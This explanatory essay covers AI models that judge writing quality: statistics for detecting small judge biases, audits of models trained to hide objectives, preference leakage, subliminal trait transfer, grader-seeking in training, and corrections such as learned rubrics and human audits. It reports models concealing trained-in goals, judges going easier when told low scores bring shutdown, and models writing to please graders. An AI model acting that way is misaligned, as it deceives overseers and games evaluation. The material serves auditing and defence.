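| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

The 2,400 pairs mentioned earlier are enough to measure a judge's rate to within two points, but they would catch the 52% tilt only about half the time. But 4,900 verdicts would cost only about $59 at the $12 per thousand quoted earlier for GPT-6.

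That figure holds only if every pair differs in the feature under test. If only one pair in 20 does, the auditor needs 98,000 comparisons. The figure also depends on a fair judge choosing each style half the time. If nobody knows how readers' preferences divide, the auditor has to measure that too, and detecting a two-point difference between judge and readers takes about 9,800 verdicts from each. Human verdicts cost far more than a cent apiece.

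Above all, the auditor has to know which feature to test. Checking 100 features at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even with a fair judge. A threshold 100 times stricter solves this and raises the number of verdicts needed only to about 11,700. Checking 1,000 features takes about 15,000 verdicts. Adding features to the list therefore requires relatively few extra verdicts, but a preference that isn't on the list can go unnoticed however many verdicts the auditor collects.

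Software can help write the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of replies to identify six possible biases in one reward model, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for judge biases that nobody named in advance. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) picked out length and formatting from a preference dataset "without being told to look for them". Finding familiar biases is a sensible first test of such methods, but a deliberate bias might be for something much more unusual.

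An auditor who suspects a particular bias can also use fewer verdicts by changing one feature of a text and having the judge repeat the comparison. Suppose adding the favoured feature changes the winner in 2% of pairs, always towards the text that has it. If the feature had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction only 3% of the time, and 400 pairs have about an 80% chance of producing at least six. Judging each pair twice takes 800 verdicts instead of 4,900. Real judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so the auditor would need more than 800.

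*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to test whether judges are lenient toward other models. Three open models judged the same 1,520 answers several times, mostly for safety. In some rounds, the instructions mentioned that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released more widely. On the two safety benchmarks, the share of answers judged unsafe fell in 46 of 72 combinations of judge, material and instruction, and rose in 16. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23% of borderline answers instead of 33%. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. Such a search can miss a paraphrase, but the result is more evidence that a judge's stated reasons don't reliably show what influenced its judgment.

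### Auditing a model that hides its aim

Auditors can also question the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of pleasing reward models and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. That audit introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Auditors also had the model continue raw text with no chat format.

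Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It found flattery reliably because flattery appears in everyday replies.

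One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a biased judge of writing: the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it had a tool that made the model write many users' messages, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and across all behaviours and tools the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

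The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a newer one might do better. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten implanted behaviours. But these techniques need a model that can write text. They would work on a chatbot prompted to act as a judge, but a reward model that outputs only a number can't write a user's message or accidentally reveal anything in its replies. To audit that kind of judge, an auditor has to rely mostly on statistics.

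### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can favour a model trained on its answers, even without recognising that model's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in a paper of the same name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The same three large models then judged the copies against each other.

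For each copy, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the rates from both teachers. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers of a small model, Mistral 7B, the teacher's rate was 23.6% above that average. If the two copies were equally good, this would mean that each teacher picked its own student about 62% of the time and the other's 38%. The bias was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. Bias was stronger for subjective questions, such as those about writing, than for mathematics.

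Small models learned much less of a large model's taste from its verdicts than from its texts. When the large models only chose between other models' answers, and the small models learned from those choices, the figure fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, which on the same assumption is roughly 53% against 47%.

The judges identified their students' answers about as well as guessing would, although a small classifier told the three copies apart 82% of the time. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove traces of style cut the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. So the judges seem to respond to an inherited style without identifying its source. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor check for favouritism.

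Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in real rankings. They class three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with GPT-4 as its judge, ranked these models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on another leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three models and the two leaderboards differ in other ways. Even a stronger result wouldn't show intent, since an outsider can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a developer arranged such a preference or failed to notice it.

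### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A style is at least visible in the text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a stranger effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model is told "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model trains on those numbers, which never mention owls, and afterwards it often names owls as its favourite animal.

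Jürß and Liò (2026) report in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the data checks earlier researchers tried could reliably detect or remove a bias transferred in this way, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their own method compares the meaning of the suspect data with that of clean data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it identified the topic of the bias with a score of 0.83 when they knew which model had produced the data, and 0.46 when they didn't.

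A judge can also pass on a trait just by choosing between texts that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote number sequences, and a judge instructed to love cats picked among them. Training the neutral model on those picks made it favour cats. But the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores before choosing the winners, which isolated the bias and made it much stronger than it would be in ordinary training.

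Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage and trained two small models on a single judge's full scores. The models wrote only lists of numbers or invented words, yet they picked up a preference for the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. Kim and Choi then tried judges instructed to love being harsh, rude or persuasive. In one case, a model trained on scores for invented words described its own manner as harsher than did a twin whose judge loved gentleness. The hidden preference accounted for at most a few per cent of the judges' effect on training, so a check of a judge's average behaviour would miss it.

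The effect is fragile so far. The trained models had under two billion parameters, and the choices implied by their answers shifted by at most one percentage point. In two of the twelve tests with harshness and similar traits, the model moved away from what the judge favored. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. Their judges also scored a text by the probability they assigned to it, whereas most judges assess the text and give a verdict. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard number experiment clearly worked in only one of four models, and failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". Anyone who wanted to spread a style would hardly need this channel, since a judge of style can reward it openly.

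### Writing for the grader

A model in training may also work out what its grader likes and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used coding style to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing a repeated step, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the longer way. The second learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the compact form more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's.

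The researchers repeated this at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, while the preference for other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. In a separate example, a prompt asked a model for a random odd number but included a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

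These experiments didn't involve prose, but a model with this tendency would presumably write to suit any taste it attributed to its judge, including one that somebody had planted. The tendency could also make audits less reliable, because an AI judge is a trained model too and might give the verdicts it expects an auditor to reward.

Researchers created the deliberate biases in all these experiments, by training or by instruction. The evidence from working systems concerns weaker or unintended effects. One example is the small shift in Vicuna's ranking. Another comes from Højmark and colleagues, who point to several leading models that, at some stage of training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. Neither finding shows that anyone has planted a bias in a judge that is in use.

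### How much harm could it do?

One can reasonably argue that a biased judge of style can't do much damage. The bias has to be small to escape notice, and a judge that picks the wordier email 52% of the time hardly affects any one tenant. A small bias matters more in a ranking of models, because two points of win rate can decide which of two closely matched models comes first. But favouritism towards a particular company is one of the first things an auditor would test for.

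Training weakens this argument, since in the earlier example a 52% preference for wordy emails led to a chatbot that wrote them 69% of the time. But this amplification also makes the bias easier to detect. By the formula above, telling 69% from 50% takes only about 50 of the chatbot's replies, compared with 4,900 of the judge's verdicts to tell 52% from 50%. An auditor who can't find a bias in the judge may therefore find it in the model trained with it. By then the habit may have reached many users and the next model's training data, as the goblins did, and someone still has to think of measuring the right trait.

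The harm also depends on what the judge favours. Wordy emails waste a little time, but a judge of tone could just as easily slightly prefer replies that speak warmly of one company or political party, and the same arithmetic would turn an even split into 69% in their favour. Each of those replies might be pleasant, accurate and well written, so a reader would have no reason to complain about any of them.

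## What reduces the errors of AI judges of quality?

An audit can reveal that an AI judge favors wordy emails, but neither the audit nor swapping the order of the emails changes that preference. To correct it, a developer needs evidence of what people like and a way to make the judge use that evidence.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Existing good writing is one source of evidence. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether standard judges recognise good writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a well-written scientific paper and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals and chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

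Ordinary rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the rubrics, the model's section scored higher than the human-written one every time. These rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so models did well by squeezing the whole paper into each section. The human authors had left out details that belonged elsewhere.

The researchers then used the human originals to improve the rubrics:

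1. A model follows a general instruction to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge scores the human text and a model's text against the rubric.
3. A second model sees the scores and the judge's brief reasons, and rewrites the general instruction so that the human text gains ground.
4. After seven rounds, the researchers keep the instruction that worked best.

The second model never saw the texts themselves, and the instruction had a maximum length so that it couldn't keep accumulating requirements. The resulting rubrics rewarded writing that was concise and stayed within the section's purpose.

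The researchers developed the rubrics using 32 sections from eight papers and tested them on 20 sections from five others. In the test, the human text first scored 4.2 points below the model's on a 10-point scale, but by the fifth round it scored 2.8 points above. That is a large reversal, but the test covered only five papers, and 2.8 was the best result of any round. An AI model had also chosen all 13 papers as the best written of 400, so the "expert" standard partly reflects an AI's judgment.

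A rubric built to separate human from machine text might reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. To check, the researchers scored human-written papers of differing quality against GPT-5.6's versions. The best-written papers led by 1.39 points and the worst by 0.37. This suggests the rubrics do measure quality, though it is a little suspicious that even the worst papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's versions.

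Li and colleagues also used the rubrics to train a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, and compared its writing with the untrained version's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on story continuations. However, the raters were the researchers themselves, and these comparisons didn't include human writing. On Wikipedia articles, the model's rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. The researchers partly blame the judge used in training. Even with the learned rubrics, a weak judge ranked a model's stories above the human ones.

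Learned rubrics don't prevent overoptimization. After one round of training on paper sections, the model's score on the rubrics it had trained with rose from 8.1 to 11.0, while its score on a second set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets fixed this. In the story experiment, the average sentence length grew from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17. Adding a small program that compared sentence length and similar features with the human text brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

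The method also makes the judge favor the taste reflected in the chosen texts. Lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment slightly preferred AI passages to those by trained writers, so fitting a judge to expert writing would probably make it agree less with such readers.

### Panels of judges

Taking a vote among several judges requires no new evidence about people, but it doesn't remove the errors that the judges share. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

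n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the ten small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, with ρ at 0.21, this gives 3.5. Doubling the panel to twenty would raise it only to 4.0. Researchers who overlook this will be overconfident. In up to 28% of the test comparisons, a difference looked statistically significant when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each pair of answers counted once.

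Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested a panel on a question of taste: where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. People compared versions of an answer that differed only in the position of the ad, and could call a tie. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. Eight leading models answered the same questions, as did Qwen3-8B, a small model, before and after training on people's answers about other conversations in the study. These are the shares of human answers that each matched, where random guessing would match about a third:

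| Judge | Ads marked as sponsored | Unmarked ads |
|---|---|---|
| Best single leading model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote did no better than the best single judge because most of the judges shared a preference, which voting could not correct. Seven of the eight liked unmarked ads best at the very end of the answer, whereas people preferred them slightly earlier, within the text.

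Much of the trained judge's lead came from ties. When people called a tie on unmarked ads, the trained judge also called a tie 53% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4. When people picked a version, GPT-5.4 matched them slightly more often. Training on human answers therefore taught the small judge to predict when people have no preference, as well as which version they prefer.

Choosing more varied judges makes their errors more independent, but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone. On a safety test where the leading models were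 weaker, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with their 68.0%.

Without human labels, a developer can't tell which judge is best, but using a panel can still protect against choosing a bad one. In the advertising study, the vote beat the worst judge by about four points in both conditions. A panel can do worse than its best member, however. On three logic datasets, Kohli's nine-judge panel roughly tied with its best member once and lost to it twice, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In Kohli's tests, more elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

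### Same description, different priorities

AI judges that disagree about which text is better often agree on what the texts are like. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers all found the first more insightful.

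The 85.9% figure probably overstates the agreement because it excludes two judges with severe position bias and every comparison where a judge was undecided or changed its answer when the order changed. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Still, much of the disagreement about winners seems to come from judges weighing attributes differently.

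This suggests keeping a judge's descriptions and changing only the weights. For each attribute, let *d* be 1 if reply A has more of it and −1 if reply B does, and let *w* be the attribute's weight. The chance of preferring A is then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

and *b* is a constant, which can be zero here. In the landlord example, A is briefer and B is warmer. A judge that gives brevity a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1 has an *s* of −0.5, so it prefers A with a probability of 38%. If 60% of readers prefer A, refitting to their choices might give weights of 1.2 and 0.8. That makes *s* 0.4 and the probability 60%, though the judge still considers B the warmer email.

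Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each of 17 datasets, and average agreement with the datasets' own labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. All 21 judges improved. The average gain was 4.0 points when one dataset with unusually obvious differences in style was excluded. Some of the labels came from AI models or benchmark rules, so the gain isn't purely in agreement with people. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, refitting the weights worked better than retraining the judge for all four models tested. With all the labels, retraining worked better for three of the four.

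Comparing each pair on 87 attributes, in both orders, takes 174 calls to the judge. Using only the six most influential attributes takes 12 calls and kept 70% to 87% of the gain, but identifying those six required using all 87 first.

The weights also let people see a judge's taste and argue about it, but people still have to decide whose taste to use. One set of weights for a whole dataset averages its readers' preferences, so the 40 who always want the warm email are still outvoted.

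### Fitting a judge to one reader

Separate weights for each reader would keep the minority from being outvoted, and Cao and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues that fits such weights for individual raters. The obstacle is the number of labels each reader would have to provide. Cao and colleagues' gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs, which would take one person two to four hours at a minute per pair. Someone with simple, consistent tastes might need far fewer.

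*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which users write and weight their own criteria, and an AI judge applies them, explains each score and suggests edits. The tool also checks the rubric itself for problems such as vague criteria. In one experiment 48 people revised a text, and in another 36 people wrote rubrics. People who used the tool improved their work more than those who had a read-only rubric or ordinary written feedback, and felt that its judgments were closer to their own. AI judges scored the quality of the work, though the researchers checked those scores against ratings by human experts.

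Bai and colleagues point out that people without training often write unclear rubrics, and that their criteria change as they read more examples. Someone may ask for "friendly" emails and discover only after reading ten that they dislike being asked how they are. AI advice on the rubric could also bring back the AI's own taste, which the user was trying to avoid. If the tool replaces "friendly" with "opens with a personal greeting", a two-line email with no greeting loses points that the user never meant to deduct.

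Telling the judge who the reader is takes even less effort, but can lead it to stereotype. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, warn that a model given only a label for a type of person may produce a stereotype instead of the variety found among real people. Even an accurate generalisation can be of limited help. Suppose half of all readers are over 50, and 60% of them prefer warm emails, compared with 40% of younger readers. Going by age raises the share of readers for whom the judge is right from 50% to 60%, but the remaining 40% get the wrong style because of their age. Li and colleagues based their simulated users on the recorded behaviour of real individuals, and a personal judge could do the same.

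A judge fitted to someone's choices will also learn that person's weakness for flattery, as the thumbs-up signal did with ChatGPT's users.

### Correcting an average with a human audit

People can also correct a judge's results without changing the judge. Suppose a judge approves the tone of 62% of 100,000 replies, and people check a random 400. They reject 51 replies that the judge approved and approve 31 that it rejected. The judge's approval rate is therefore too high by (51 − 31)/400, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 57%.

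This method is called prediction-powered inference. With approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

corrected rate = judge's rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict)

where the average covers only the checked replies. The result has no systematic error however biased the judge is, as long as the checked replies are a random sample and the checkers' verdicts count as correct. If the checkers are novelists, the corrected figure is the novelists' approval rate.

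The differences between the judge and the checkers have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 0.45/√400, or 4.4 points. The true rate is probably between 53% and 61%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 checks instead of 400. Having the AI judge another 100,000 replies would barely reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample that humans checked.

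The 400 human verdicts alone would have given 57% with a margin of 4.9 points. Adding the 100,000 AI verdicts improves precision only about as much as adding 80 more human verdicts would. A refined version of the method, which gives the AI judge less weight when its verdicts match people's less closely, would cut the margin to 4.0 points, about what 200 more human verdicts would achieve.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with people is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example scores 0.34 on this measure, though it agrees with people on almost 80% of replies. Better judges save more human work, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of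 human labels needed by more than half.

Arawjo's simulations show that scores need the correction even when the judge agrees well with people, which is when many researchers skip it. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random noise to hide any remaining bias. In a demonstration with a real judge, agreement with human raters was "substantial", yet the uncorrected scores produced a highly significant result that was entirely false, even though several judges had been combined. Arawjo's software corrects such results but requires at least 15 human labels.

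An audit corrects only the average it measures. It doesn't identify which of the other 99,600 verdicts are wrong, so it can't help a student whose essay received one of those wrong verdicts. It can correct a ranking of models only if people check a sample from each one, because subtracting 5 points from every model's score leaves the order unchanged. Small groups need their own samples too. If 5% of the replies went to readers of a particular dialect, only about 20 of the 400 checks would cover those replies, and the margin of error for that group would be about 20 points.

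### Sending contested items to people

A developer can reduce errors in individual verdicts by letting the judge decide the easy cases and sending the rest to people. How much work this saves depends on how well the judge's output separates easy cases from hard ones. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 logic items, and their answer matched the majority of 100 people on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the panel's vote matched the majority only about 63% of the time. Accepting the unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to people would have saved 32% of the human work and, if people always gave the majority's answer, cut the errors from 280 to 29.

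Unanimity among AI judges is weaker evidence on questions of taste, where Arena's voters often disagreed with a verdict even when all twelve models agreed on it. A developer who accepted every unanimous verdict would also never learn what readers with minority preferences think.

Another option is to have people decide the pairs on which a judge changes its verdict when the order is reversed. In the advertising study, the steadiest judge did this on about 24% of comparisons, so people would have had to decide only about a quarter of them. But a judge that always prefers ads at the end gives the same verdict in both orders, so people would never see the pairs where its bias is strongest.

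An evaluation system can also use a judge's own confidence to choose which cases to escalate. Kohli describes Trust or Escalate, a method by Jung and colleagues that does this with provable guarantees. Confidence may be a poor guide when judging prose, though, because the judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge* were confident even when they performed close to chance.

Several people should read each contested email, since one reader's answer shows only that reader's taste. The developer also needs a separate random sample for the audit, because the judge is wrong most often on contested emails, and using them to correct the average would make it look worse than it is.
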